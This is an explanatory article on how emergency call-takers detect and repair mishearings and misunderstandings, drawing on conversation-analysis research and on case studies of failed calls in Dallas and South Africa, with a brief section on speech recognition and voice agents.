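# Clarification and repair: how emergency call-takers handle misunderstanding, and whether language models do the same

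## What is conversational repair, and how does an emergency call work?

Conversational repair is how people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. One person says "Sorry?" or "Which street?", the other repeats or rephrases, and the conversation continues. People do this so routinely in everyday conversation that they rarely remember it. Repair matters more on a call to an emergency number such as 911, 112 or 999, because the call-taker, who answers the phone and gathers the facts, has to get an accurate address and report from a stranger, by ear and in a hurry. In some centres, a different person then dispatches the help.

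In an invented call, a caller says, "There is smoke coming from the house next door at fifteen Alder Street," and the call-taker hears "fifty". The two words differ mainly in stress and a final "n", and a bad line can obscure both. "Fifteen" is the trouble source, the word or stretch of talk that causes the difficulty. If the call-taker asks "Which number?", that question is the repair initiation, the turn that signals trouble. The repair is complete when the caller answers "Fifteen, one five" and the call-taker hears it correctly.

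The vocabulary goes back to *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), in which Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks worked out the mechanism from a large collection of taped everyday talk. They chose the word "repair" over "correction" because people also repair talk that contains no mistake, for instance while searching for a name, and let some plain errors pass. Anything a person says can be a trouble source, even if it is correct, like the number the Alder Street caller gave. An initiation also doesn't guarantee a repair. In one recording, a man asks a friend's opinion, the friend says "Hm?", and the man answers "Forget it" instead of repeating the question.

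### Who repairs, and when

Who starts a repair and who finishes it are separate matters. Schegloff and colleagues call the person whose words caused the trouble "self" and anyone else "other", which gives four combinations. All of them could turn up on Alder Street:

- The caller says "at fifty, no, fifteen Alder Street". She has started the repair and finished it.
- She gropes for the street name and the call-taker supplies "Alder?". She started it, the call-taker finished it.
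- The call-taker asks "Which number?" and she says "fifteen". The call-taker started it, she finished it.
- The call-taker, looking at a map on which Alder Street stops at number thirty, says "You mean fifteen." The call-taker has done both jobs.

Nearly all repairs begin within three turns, counting the turn that contains the trouble source. The speaker has the first chance to start a repair, either during that turn or in the brief pause after it. The listener can start one in the next turn. If the listener replies without doing so, the speaker has another chance in the third turn.

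That last chance is third-position repair, which Schegloff (1992) examined in *Repair after Next Turn*. The listener hasn't noticed a problem, and the speaker discovers the misunderstanding only from the listener's reply. In one of the recordings, from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing out shelters. "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," the press officer says. Such turns tend to use the same parts in the same order: a "no", a rejection of the wrong reading, then "I mean" and the right one, though speakers often leave a part out. Schegloff called this the "last structurally provided defense" of shared understanding in conversation, but it works only if the reply reveals the misreading. If the call-taker says "Engines are on their way to fifty Alder Street", the caller can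 say "No, I meant fifteen", but "Okay, they're on their way" gives her nothing to correct. This is the case for read-back, repeating a captured detail aloud so that the caller can confirm or correct it.

Across all these positions, speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, using "preference" as a technical term for how conversation works rather than what anyone wants. Speakers correct themselves more often partly because they get the earliest opportunities to do so. In addition, a listener who starts a repair usually only points out the trouble and lets the speaker fix it, even when the listener plainly knows the answer. For example, when one man says he likes the waiter over there, his friend says "Wait-er?" and the man replies, "Waitress, sorry."

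Listeners also let the speaker finish before they initiate repair, and often wait a little longer. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in the primer *Repair*, cite timings by the linguist Kobin Kendrick showing that ordinary changes of speaker take about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and that turns in which a listener initiates repair come about 400 to 600 milliseconds later than that. A caller who hears the extra half second of silence may well add "one five" without being asked.

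Emergency call-takers also have a simpler reason to let callers correct themselves. The caller can see the house, so the call-taker's own correction is at best a good guess. The 1977 paper notes one apparent exception to the pattern, that adults correct children outright, and suggests from limited data that the same might hold for anyone still learning to do something. If that is right, a call-taker who bluntly corrects a second-language speaker risks treating the caller as a language learner rather than a witness.

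### Three ways to signal trouble

Suppose the call-taker does notice a problem with the number. They could ask "Sorry?", an open request, which shows that there is a problem but not where it is. They could ask "Which number?", a restricted request, which identifies the part that needs fixing. Or they could ask "Fifty?", a restricted offer or candidate understanding, which is a guess for the caller to confirm or correct.

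The 1977 paper ranked such forms from weak to strong by how well they locate the trouble, and observed that people move to a stronger form when a weak one fails. One listener, told that a cousin "teaches there", asks "Where?", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?" That evidence was all in English, so Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared twelve languages to see whether the pattern holds elsewhere. The languages came from eight families on five continents and included Mandarin, Russian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. The researchers filmed informal talk among family and friends, took ten-minute segments from as many different interactions as they could, and coded every case in which a listener initiated repair.

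The 48.5 hours of conversation studied contained 2,053 repair initiations, or about one every 1.4 minutes. After each initiation, another followed within about four minutes 95% of the time. The same three types of initiation appeared in every language studied and made up 92% of cases on average.

| Type | On Alder Street | What the caller has to supply | Mean length of the listener's turn, in written characters |
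|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Sorry?" | Usually the whole sentence again | 3.7 |
| Restricted request | "Which number?" | The number | 10.4 |
| Restricted offer | "Fifty?" | "Yes", or "no" and the number | 13.0 |

When the listener's question is longer and more specific, the speaker's answer is shorter relative to the original utterance, so more of the work shifts to the listener. A listener who asks "Which number?" shows that they caught everything else, so the speaker only has to repeat the number. Together, the question and answer are about as long as the turn they fix. When repairs were paired with randomly chosen turns instead, they were about 1.7 times as long as the turn.

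Dingemanse and colleagues found that people ask for clarification as specifically as they can. The researchers interpret this as a kind of altruism, since saying "Huh?" every time would take less effort. Self-interest could also explain some of it, because someone who asks "Which number?" gets the number sooner.

The way listeners initiate repair depends on the conditions. The estimated chance that an initiation would be the open kind was 39% when nothing interfered, 78% with noise, and 76% when talk overlapped or the listener was busy with something else. All three problems can easily occur in an emergency call, with shouting behind the caller, two people speaking at once, and a call-taker who types while listening. The chance fell to 9% when the unclear turn was an answer to a question, presumably because a listener who has asked something knows roughly what to expect. Much of what callers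 say is in answer to questions. The rate of one initiation per 1.4 minutes is not a safe estimate for emergency calls, where strangers talk by phone under pressure, but the effects of noise and expectation probably apply there too.

Measuring repair is also harder than counting question words, because "Huh?" can have uses other than repair, and a person may repeat your words to show agreement. Schegloff (1997), in *Practices and Actions*, went through some 1,350 candidate cases and set aside those that only looked like repair.

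Of the three forms, "Fifty?" is the best for catching the mistake because it lets the caller hear the wrong number. "Sorry?" and "Which number?" both prompt the caller to repeat "fifteen", which the call-taker may mishear again. Albert and de Ruiter describe candidate understandings like "Fifty?" as the most secure check available, but also as cumbersome. This is compatible with the finding that they take the least effort from the speaker, because a correct guess needs only a "yes" and only a wrong one makes the exchange longer. On an emergency call, a wrong guess is worth the extra time because the caller can correct it.

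### How much understanding is enough?

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan use the term "grounding" for the work a speaker and listener do together to reach understanding. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then has to accept it by giving some evidence of having understood. Grounding ends when both people believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

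The last three words of that definition matter most. In casual talk, people accept slight evidence that they have been understood, such as an "uh huh", a fitting reply, or continued attention. When exact wording matters, they want more. Clark and Brennan report that in British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. In another of their examples, a man gives his address as "forty-nine Skipton Place". The other speaker says "Forty-one", the man corrects this with "Nine, nine", and the other speaker then says "Forty-nine, Skipton Place". This is the Alder Street problem, but the speakers caught it within two turns because the listener said the number out loud.

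Two people can also differ on how much evidence of understanding they need. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps checking whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the child is satisfied. A caller who has clearly said "fifteen Alder Street" may feel that this is enough, while the call-taker, who has to send an engine there, has reason to want confirmation. Checking is harder by telephone because neither can see the other nod, frown or point at the house.

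Grounding also helps to distinguish two kinds of failure. Clark and Brennan list four states a listener may be in: not noticing that the speaker said anything, noticing but not hearing properly, hearing correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. In a non-understanding, the listener knows they have not fully understood, as when a call-taker catches only "fif-something Alder Street" and asks for the number. In a misunderstanding, the listener wrongly believes they have understood, as when the call-taker mishears the number as "fifty", types 50, and moves on to the next question.

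A listener can initiate repair, with "Sorry?" or "Which number?", only after noticing trouble, so these questions don't catch a misunderstanding the listener is unaware of. It has to come to light some other way, usually when the listener says the wrong interpretation aloud for another reason. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a synthesis of nine research fields, treats misunderstanding that neither party notices as the most consequential kind. For example, a call-taker who mishears an address as "Fifty Alder Street" may not question it, because it is a plausible place for a fire.

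### The phases of an emergency call

Emergency calls usually move through five phases in a recognisable order. Whalen and Zimmerman (1987), in *Sequential and institutional contexts in calls for help*, argued that callers and call-takers build these calls from the ordinary sequences of conversation, adapted to the purpose of the call. They leave out the pleasantries and have little freedom to change the subject.

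In the **opening**, the call-taker answers with the name of the service or a question such as "What is the emergency?" The call-taker must check that they and the caller can hear each other and that the caller has reached the right service. Many centres also ask for a location or a callback number immediately, in case the line drops.

The **request** comes next. Some callers ask for help outright, others report an event ("There's a fire"), and others only describe what they see. The Alder Street caller only describes smoke, so the call-taker has to work out what is wrong, whether it is an emergency, and which service to send.

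The **questions** come between the request and the answer to it. The call-taker must find out exactly where the trouble is, what is happening, who is hurt or in danger, and what the crew will meet on arrival. On a medical call, the call-taker also uses the answers to judge how serious the patient's condition is and what first aid the caller could give. Clarification questions, which ask the speaker to resolve something unclear, missing or ambiguous before the listener acts, fit naturally in this phase. The invented call needs one even if the call-taker hears every word, because "The house next door at fifteen Alder Street" could mean that the smoke is at number fifteen or that the caller is. Callers often get angry because they think the questions are delaying help, although in some centres a dispatcher is already sending help while the call-taker asks them.

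In the **response**, the call-taker says that help is coming, or explains why it is not, and may give instructions. By this point the call-taker must be sure that the address on the screen is the one the caller meant and that the caller knows what to do until help arrives. The caller now has what she called for, so she has less reason to stay on the line.

The **closing** is short, often just a thank-you. The call-taker needs to know that the caller has nothing urgent to add and, where it matters, that someone can reach the caller again by phone. After the call ends, a wrong house number goes uncorrected until a crew looks for the smoke or somebody calls again.

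Real calls are less orderly than this. The Alder Street caller gives her reason for calling and the address in her first sentence, before anyone has asked for either. The call-taker may therefore still be working out what sort of call it is when the caller gives the address, the detail that most needs checking.

Software can now do parts of this listening. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text, and researchers usually score it by word error rate, the number of word errors divided by the number of words spoken. Language models are the kind of system behind chatbots, and a language agent is a language model that acts through tools or in conversation to complete a task. A voice agent is a language agent that listens and speaks, either by using ASR and synthetic speech or by processing the audio directly.

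Any of these can turn "fifteen" into "fifty". Abbaschian argues that an AI system which writes or alters messages between people cannot notice its own misreading and has no social reason to hesitate. This is a theoretical conclusion that tests of actual systems may not support. The same paper cites a 2016 experimental finding by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie that people are less likely to initiate repair when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. If that holds for frightened callers, a voice agent would have to catch more of its own mistakes than a human call-taker does, because fewer callers would point them out.

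## How do call-takers check and correct what they hear?

Much of the checking on an emergency call concerns where to send help. Upser's *Information problems arising from location enquiries in Estonian emergency calls* examined callers' answers to 140 questions about location in 50 calls. About 44% of the answers (about 62, or more than one per call on average) caused a problem. In 90% of those, the information itself was inadequate. All other causes, including mishearing, accounted for about six answers. The inadequate answers break down as follows, with counts calculated from the percentages.

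| What was wrong with the information | Share | Answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| The caller did not have it | 30% | 17 |
| The caller had it but did not convey it well enough | 30% | 17 |
| Caller and call-taker saw the place differently | 20% | 11 |
| It was out of date | 9% | 5 |
| The caller was unsure of it | 9% | 5 |
| What the call-taker asked for did not exist | 2% | 1 |

Differences in perspective arise because the caller can see the place itself, while the call-taker has only what the map marks. "The house with the blue gate, just past the bend" helps anybody standing on Alder Street, but a call-taker can't find it with a map search. Upser adds that the problem may start with the caller, the call-taker or a third person, and that some problems can't be solved during the call. Fifty calls from one country is a small sample, and the last three rows rest on a handful of answers.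 Even so, the range of causes explains why call-takers need several ways of checking, since asking a caller to repeat herself doesn't help if she never knew the street name.

### Saying it back

Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *Hijacking the dispatch protocol*, studied 200 calls to the ambulance service in Perth, Western Australia. All were for patients whom paramedics found in cardiac arrest, meaning the heart had stopped pumping blood. The call-takers typically confirmed an address by reading it back or by asking the caller to repeat it. Asking the caller to repeat the address is the weaker check, because the caller never hears what the call-taker has recorded.

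Call-takers also read back events. One Perth caller mentioned early on that her husband had fallen over, but left this out when the call-taker asked what had happened. The call-taker checked by asking "okay so you said he fell over?" and the caller repeated the words. The call-taker then added "and not answering", the caller said "yes", and both facts went into the record.

A read-back confirms only that the call-taker heard correctly. In another of the Perth calls, a young woman's father called out from the background that her mother was having a seizure. The daughter passed this on, the call-taker repeated "she's having a seizure", and the daughter answered "yeah a bad one". Everyone had heard correctly, but paramedics found the mother in cardiac arrest.

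A candidate understanding goes a little further than a read-back: the call-taker offers a guess based on what the caller has said so far. *Managing Medical Emergency Calls* (Hedman, 2016), a study of a Swedish emergency control centre, includes an exchange with both techniques. A doctor is telling a caller how to resuscitate a kidney patient if the patient stops breathing, and the caller says he has not done that. "You haven't done that no," the doctor repeats. The caller then corrects himself, saying he has practised mouth-to-mouth on "the dolls". The doctor offers "You have blown air at least", and the caller says "Yes". The repeat gave the caller a chance to correct himself, and the guess established roughly how much he could do, which was all the doctor needed to continue.

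Hedman found that the Swedish call-takers mainly used yes-no questions when asking about patients. These are quick to answer, but their wording can make the answer confusing. When a Perth call-taker said "so you can't wake up your husband", the caller said "no" to confirm this, whereas a "no" to "Fifty?" would mean the guess was wrong. People rarely have trouble with this in conversation, but on a bad line it is safer to word a guess so that "yes" confirms it.

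### Spelling it out

Spelling helps with names. The call-taker asks for the street letter by letter and can stop once the screen shows only one match. "Alder" and "Elder" differ by a vowel that a poor line can blur, but the first letter distinguishes them if the call-taker hears it correctly. B, D and P sound alike by phone, so people add a word, as in "D for David". Saying a number digit by digit works the same way, as with "one five" in the Alder Street call.

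Spelling is slow, and some call-takers cut it short when they are confident of the name. One of the Perth callers, who thought her husband had just died, gave her address and began to spell the street. The call-taker, who had been saying "yes" throughout, talked over her with "I've got it". This saved a few seconds, but the reply didn't repeat the street name, so the caller couldn't have told from it whether the call-taker had the wrong street.

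### Offering a choice

A call-taker who is unsure which of two things the caller said can offer both, as in "One five or five zero?" A distracted caller can't answer this with a bare "yes", as they could with "Fifty?" But the call-taker has to know the possibilities. If the real number is sixteen, a choice between fifteen and fifty may push the caller towards a wrong answer.

The best evidence on questions of this kind comes from the opening line of Dutch emergency calls, where the call-taker needs to know which service to connect. The national 112 centre used to answer with "Alarmcentrale 112, wie wilt u spreken?" ("who do you want to speak to?"), which is a wh-question, an open question built on a word such as "who", "what" or "where". Tom Koole, a communication researcher at the University of Groningen, began with a corpus of 120 calls and found a mismatch between what callers thought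 they had to do and what the call-takers needed from them. For instance, a caller might be ready to describe a fire when the call-taker needs to hear "fire service".

Koole and a colleague then ran an experiment on more than 2,000 calls at the centre, comparing the wh-question with an alternative question, which lists the possible answers. Callers who heard the alternatives gave significantly more answers of the kind the question asked for. When they answered in some other way, they more often treated their answer as a departure from what the call-taker wanted, which speakers typically do by hesitating or giving a reason. "Significantly" here means that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, not that it was large, because with 2,000 calls even a modest difference can be statistically significant.

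*Alarmcentrale 112, wilt u Politie, Brandweer of Ambulance?*, a Utrecht University thesis, covers a nine-day pilot in which the 112 emergency centre tried its original line and two new ones. Call length did not differ significantly between the three. The thesis still recommended the wording in its title ("do you want police, fire service or ambulance?") because callers who heard the original line were hard to steer.

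The University of Groningen's *Emergency calls* (2014) reports that the 112 centre had recently changed its protocol, partly on the basis of Koole's research. In *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (Van Nispen and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022), a written exchange in the Dutch parliament, the justice minister described a fixed protocol in which call-takers ask where the caller is and whether they want the police, the fire service or an ambulance.

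Calls did get shorter in a South African trial of a different opening. In *When seconds count*, Penn, Koole and Nattrass (2016) studied the first moments of ambulance calls and designed a short greeting like "Ambulance service, Simon speaking". According to The Psychologist, call-takers used it for one 12-hour shift of 1,100 calls, and the average call was four seconds shorter than on the previous shift, or about 73 minutes in total. However, shifts can differ in their staff and in the emergencies that come in, so comparing only two is weak evidence that the greeting shortened the calls.

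### Landmarks and maps

When an address fails, the caller can describe the place in another way, which researchers call a place reformulation. In *Local expertise and landmarks in place reformulations during emergency medical calls*, Nattrass, Watermeyer and colleagues (2017) studied recorded calls to a South African ambulance service and held focus groups with its staff. Some reformulations followed a slip by the caller, and others happened because the call-taker did not recognise the place. Earlier research on place names had described both. The South African calls also contained a third problem, in which the call-taker struggled to match the caller's description to any location the computer offered. The two people may then understand each other and still have no address to send an ambulance to.

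Landmarks help with all of these. On Alder Street, the call-taker might ask what is nearby and learn of a school across the road. They would then find the school on the map, ask which side of it the smoke is on and how many houses along, and read the result back. This connects what the caller can see to a place marked on the map. That connection was missing in the 20% of Estonian problems that came from seeing the place differently.

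Nattrass and colleagues found that landmarks seemed to make calls more efficient when both people knew the area, and they recommend that computer systems draw on local expertise too. They based this judgement on recordings and focus groups rather than a timed comparison. Call-takers don't need to have all the local knowledge themselves, because they can also get it from colleagues. *Local expertise at an emergency call centre* (Normark and Randall, 2005) describes how staff at SOS Alarm, the Swedish emergency call service, shared such knowledge with one another.

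The call-taker can also compare what they heard with a record on the screen. Several of the Perth call-takers followed an address or a telephone number with a remark such as "that matches our system". The record does not depend on the call-taker's hearing, so a match is good evidence that they heard correctly. It is weaker evidence of where the emergency is, because the Alder Street caller might be phoning from number fifteen about the house next door, and number fifteen would still match the record.

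The second source can be imprecise for mobile calls. NENA's *Next Generation 9-1-1 Guide for 9-1-1 Authorities* (2020), from the US association for 911 services, explains that older systems route a mobile call by the location of a nearby cell tower, which may be far from the caller or even in another jurisdiction. Newer systems can pass on better location data when phone companies supply it. According to *Recommended Best Practices*, a US document on such supplementary data, the benefit depends partly on how the call-taker uses the information.

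A call-taker who missed something can sometimes hear it again without asking the caller to repeat it. The Government of the Netherlands' *What happens when I call 112 from a landline* says that centres record all calls and that operators can listen back if they did not catch everything. This helps only if the operator already suspects a problem. The operator can also ring back, because the caller's number appears on the screen.

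### What the official rules ask for

The Medical Priority Dispatch System, the scripted protocol that the Perth call-takers followed, has the most detailed rules in this research. Riou and colleagues report that about 3,000 centres worldwide use it. The call-taker must first get the address, with a question such as "what's the exact address of the emergency?", and then the telephone number. If a caller doesn't answer, the call-taker should repeat the same sentence. In Perth, call-takers verified the address immediately after the caller gave it, by repeating it, asking for it again or announcing a match with the system.

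The script also limits how call-takers may check what they hear by prohibiting leading questions throughout the call. Riou and colleagues note that "so your husband collapsed?" could count as one. The rule is sensible because a frightened caller may agree to whatever the call-taker suggests. But this kind of question is also one of the quickest ways to check, and the rule makes it risky for call-takers whose calls are audited against the protocol.

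In the United States, centres write their own procedures, and NENA's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available* presents a national standard they can build on. The aim is for callers to get consistent treatment across jurisdictions. Under the standard, centres should also answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds.

### Callers who answer before the question

A fixed order of questions causes difficulty when callers do not follow it. In 66 of the 200 Perth calls, the caller said what was wrong before the call-taker asked, which Riou and colleagues call pre-empting the reason for the call. One caller, when asked for the address, replied that her boyfriend was foaming at the mouth.

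Call-takers interrupted ten of these callers before they could state the problem. In 19 of the 66 calls, the call-taker asked for the address again without showing that they had heard the problem. Sometimes they had heard it. One call-taker asked the woman whose husband was dead for her address without mentioning him, but had typed "? husband dead" into the record, which the caller could not know.

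In the call about the supposed seizure, this had much more serious consequences. The daughter gave the address and added "she can't breathe", but the call-taker was reading the address back at the same time. When the call-taker later asked what had happened, the daughter described a collapse and odd noises but did not mention breathing. The call-taker asked directly whether her mother was breathing, and the daughter said her mother was "finding it hard to breathe". "But is she breathing," the call-taker asked. The daughter said "yeah", and the call-taker accepted this answer.

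People in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp or gurgle for a few minutes, and callers often mistake this for breathing. The call-taker did not recognise the arrest and so gave no instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and rescue breaths that keep some blood and oxygen moving. The mother died. Riou and colleagues suggest that the daughter's first words could have changed the course of the call if the call-taker had registered them. The mother might still have died, since only about 4% of cardiac arrest patients attended by paramedics in Perth between 1997 and 2014 lived to leave hospital.

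Pre-emption also affects what callers say later. Once the call-taker has the address and number, the script continues with "okay tell me exactly what happened". A caller who has already said that her husband has collapsed tends to hear this as a request for more details. One such caller described her husband's asthma and upset stomach before saying that she couldn't wake him. Others had nothing to add. Ten of the 66 callers who had pre-empted (15%) began their answer with "I don't know" or "dunno", compared with six of the other 134 (4%), a statistically significant difference.

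In seven calls, the call-taker dropped the scripted line and repeated the caller's earlier words as a candidate understanding for the caller to confirm. One asked, "So your husband's collapsed?" and the caller said "yes love". All the callers treated the repetition as a request for confirmation and usually answered in a few words, though one added that the patient was not breathing. The exchange confirmed the problem within seconds and showed the caller that the call-taker had been listening. Riou and colleagues consider the technique effective, but they do not recommend changing the protocol based on so few examples. They suggest testing whether it saves time.

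Changing the order of the questions would not obviously help. Another widely used system, Criteria-Based Dispatch, asks for the problem before the address. Riou and colleagues cite a comparison of Oslo, which used that system, with Richmond in the United States, which used the same system as Perth. The two centres did not differ significantly in how well they recognised cardiac arrest. The cities differ in many other ways, so this is not strong evidence that the order makes no difference.

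### When call-takers leave trouble unrepaired

Sometimes call-takers notice a problem with understanding and decide not to address it. In *The trajectory of repairs in the defibrillator sequence*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2022) studied 58 emergency calls about cardiac arrest in which a defibrillator, a portable device that can deliver a shock to the heart, was mentioned. The call-taker needs to know whether one is nearby, but not every caller knows the word.

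If a caller responds with "A what?", the call-taker can complete the repair by explaining what a defibrillator is and asking again, which may settle whether one is available. The call-taker can also drop the subject and start the caller on CPR. Perera and colleagues found that both mutual understanding (intersubjectivity) and moving the talk forward (progressivity) influenced the calls. Conversation analysts describe the two as being in tension.

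Abandoning the repair can be the skilled choice because the caller could be doing CPR instead. The survival rate in cardiac arrest falls by about 5.5% for every minute without treatment, according to a 1993 study that Riou and colleagues cite. CPR needs no equipment and can begin as soon as the caller understands the instructions, whereas a call-taker may explain what a defibrillator is only to learn that there isn't one in the building. A caller at home who has never heard of a defibrillator probably doesn't own one, but a caller at a sports club or shopping centre may have walked past one without knowing what it was called.

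A colleague can also take over the question of whether there is a defibrillator nearby. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, a study of Western Australian call-takers' experiences, one call-taker describes looking up nearby defibrillators while a colleague handles a resuscitation. Several call-takers wanted more help of this kind. When a colleague is searching, the call-taker can leave the caller's "A what?" unanswered without giving up on finding a defibrillator.

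Call-takers can leave something unclear to keep the call moving only if the next step can go ahead safely without it. Those who dropped the defibrillator question could do so because a caller can do CPR without knowing what a defibrillator is. An address has to be clear because the ambulance crew needs to know where to go. The call-taker who accepted "yeah" from a caller who had just said that her mother was finding it hard to breathe also kept the call moving, but that answer needed checking, because a call-taker who wrongly believes that the patient is breathing will not ask for CPR.

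### What counts as skill

A call-taker may follow the script closely or adapt to the caller, and it is not obvious which is more skilled. Neel (2014), in *It's a two way street*, examined repair in 101 calls to a South African ambulance centre. In 48 of them, the caller was a member of the public. The other 53 came from operators at 107, a general emergency number, who were fellow professionals passing on what a member of the public had told them.

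The type and purpose of the repairs followed different patterns in the two sets of calls. In both, people chose their strategies by continually estimating what the other person knew. Neel found that the greater shared knowledge between two professionals was not necessarily an advantage. Rigid adherence to routine was the greater constraint, and the more closely participants kept to it, the less responsive they were to each other. Neel accepts that a centre needs routine to handle a large volume of calls, and concludes that a successful call depends on the call-taker's judicious use of repair within it.

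Auditors can penalise a turn that researchers admire. Under the protocol in Perth, leaving out a scripted question counts as a "Moderate Deviation", so a call-taker can lose marks for saying "so your husband's collapsed?" instead of the official line. Both views have merit, because researchers can see how well the turn fits that call, while auditors have to consider what would happen if every call-taker improvised, including those who guess badly.

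Repeated checking can also do harm. Nattrass and Watermeyer (2024) note in *Where Trouble Starts* that call-takers who doubt a caller typically reveal it by repeatedly asking for confirmation or clarification. A caller may therefore take a second "What number was that?" as a sign of disbelief. A skilled call-taker checks a detail without seeming to question the caller's honesty. Giving a short reason, such as "I want to get the ambulance to the right door", would probably help. In the University of Warwick's *Act of Questioning*, a training exercise based on 999 calls, trainees consider how a question's design, intonation and timing affect a caller's ability to answer accurately.

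Most of this research describes call-takers at work without first establishing which of them are expert, and it rarely connects a technique with what happened to the patient. When researchers call a practice effective, they usually mean that the caller's next turn went well, such as a quick "yes love" instead of a story about asthma. That is evidence about the conversation, and for a detail such as a house number it may be enough. Because the Perth collection contains only confirmed cardiac arrests, it cannot show how often the same shortcuts would mislead a call-taker when the patient has merely fainted. The experiments in the Netherlands and South Africa did compare different wordings on real calls, but only for opening lines. A different kind of study would be needed to measure how many wrong addresses read-backs catch and how long each read-back takes.

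## When does repair fail on emergency calls?

Read-back and spelling help when a call-taker has misheard a word. They help much less when both people have heard the words but one has misjudged what the other is trying to do. Several notorious emergency calls went wrong this way.

### The Dallas call

On 5 January 1984, Larry Boff phoned the Dallas fire department for an ambulance because his stepmother was having difficulty breathing. He reached one of five nurses who screened such calls. *Nurse argued, and woman died*, an NZPA-Reuter report from that March, quotes the department's transcript. The nurse argued with Boff for three minutes and insisted on speaking to his stepmother, although he was trying to explain that she could not talk. When he asked why no ambulance was coming, the nurse said, "Sir, we can only come out on life-threatening emergencies, O.K.?" Boff replied that this was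 a life-threatening emergency.

The nurse passed Boff to her supervisor, a fire captain, who told him to answer her questions. Boff said, "All right, what are they before she dies?" and asked what the hell they wanted. The captain threatened to hang up if he cursed again.

Boff hung up. His roommate called back six minutes later and ran into the same problems with the same nurse, who sent an ambulance only after hearing that the two men thought the woman was dead. The ambulance arrived 12 minutes after Boff's call began, and the paramedics pronounced her dead. Other accounts differ on details. Park (2019), in *The simple words that saves lives*, writes that the dispatcher hung up and that paramedics set out 13 minutes later. In all the accounts, the argument lasted several minutes.

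Park quotes the sociologist Tanya Stivers, who thinks the nurse asked the questions to get basic information so that she could help, while the caller found them antagonistic. That explains much of the anger, but it is a little generous to the nurse, who was also deciding whether to send anyone at all and had told Boff so. He had reason to see the questions as an obstacle to getting his stepmother an ambulance.

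Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen (1988) analyzed this call in detail in *When words fail*. They argue that what words achieve depends on where they come in the conversation and how the other person treats them. A caller who opens with "this is a life-threatening emergency" is reporting an emergency, but Boff said it immediately after the nurse had given him a reason for not sending help, so he could sound like he was arguing. His statement that his stepmother couldn't talk may have been heard the same way. It was important information about a woman with breathing trouble, but it was also a refusal to do what the nurse had asked.

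Third-position repair depends on a reply that reveals the misunderstanding, and Boff's replies revealed it clearly. "What are they before she dies?" shows that he thought the questions were delaying help. The captain could have explained what the nurse needed to know and why, but he responded to the swearing instead. Boff kept insisting that the call was urgent, when describing his stepmother's condition might have helped him more. Another supervisor later told reporters that she took profanity as a sign that "something is really wrong".

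Svennevig (2012), in *On being heard in emergency calls*, traced a similar escalation through three consecutive calls by one caller in another fatal case. Each party took the other's uncooperative turns as hostile. Further attempts to clarify can then worsen the conflict, because the caller hears a repeated question as more obstruction and the call-taker hears a complaint as more abuse.

The Dallas department fired the nurse, demoted the captain and suspended nurse screening, according to The Hereford Brand (1984), a Texas newspaper. Some ambulance services tell call-takers to send help immediately when a caller is audibly distressed, without assessing the priority of the call. Nattrass and Watermeyer report that the nurse lost her job for not following such a rule. The rule lets an ambulance leave before the caller and call-taker agree about the questions, but it doesn't help callers who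 sound calm.

### A calm caller and the wrong suburb

Nattrass and Watermeyer studied a call of that sort. A young man rang a South African emergency number from a house on a golfing estate where three members of his family were dead or dying of axe wounds and a fourth had a serious brain injury. A court later convicted him of the murders. The researchers analysed the first 6 minutes and 24 seconds of the call, which lasted more than 23 minutes, and compared the recording with what the call-taker and the caller said in court.

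The call included an ordinary mishearing. The caller gave a street name, "Geske" in the published transcript, and the call-taker said "Heshke?" He spelled it, and she had the name a few turns later. But her computer found a Geske Street only in another suburb, and when she looked up his telephone number on a police system, it showed a different street. She then asked for nearby landmarks, which usually works well at this centre.

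By this time she suspected a hoax. She told the court that she had asked for landmarks and surrounding streets to check that he was where he said he was. She had also mentioned the police several times, as she had done before to discourage pranksters. She had some reason to suspect a hoax, since 35,374 of the centre's 238,350 calls (15%) in the six months before the trial had been hoaxes.

The caller took the questions at face value. He said in court that he had suppressed his frustration because he thought the delay was due to a "technical issue", and on the recording he patiently repeats the address and names a clubhouse, a shopping mall and a petrol station as landmarks. His patience also counted against him, as Boff's anger had in Dallas. The call-taker testified that callers with such emergencies normally interrupt and get agitated, and that this one was "just cool and calm".

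While they worked on the address, neither of them mentioned what the emergency was. The caller had opened by saying that he needed an ambulance and "lots of", but the call-taker cut in to confirm the ambulance and then asked his name. Later he began a sentence with "everyone else is" and she asked for his contact number. About three-quarters of the way through the transcript, she asked whether he was the patient, and he said for the first time that someone had attacked his family.

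His lawyer argued that he sounded unemotional because speech therapy for a childhood stutter had taught him to speak slowly. Nattrass and Watermeyer consider the evidence of a stutter inconclusive, but they think his hesitations made him less credible. His guilt may also account for some of what the call-taker found strange. Even so, the injuries were real, so she was wrong about the point that mattered on the call. The researchers conclude that call-takers should press early for a description of what happened and not judge whether a call is genuine by how upset the caller sounds.

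*Misplaced mistrust* (Garcia and Parmer, 1999) examines how a 911 call-taker came to disbelieve someone reporting a genuine emergency. It describes call-takers as having an "attitude of doubt", which helps a service ration ambulances but puts some genuine callers at risk.

### When details crowd out the danger

A call-taker can believe the caller and still miss the danger. In *‘Something really weird has happened’*, Garcia (2015) analysed a call in which the caller failed to convince the call-taker that the matter was urgent. Garcia found that both contributed to this failure. Details such as the caller's identity, location and role repeatedly obscured the potential for danger, which Garcia calls the big picture.

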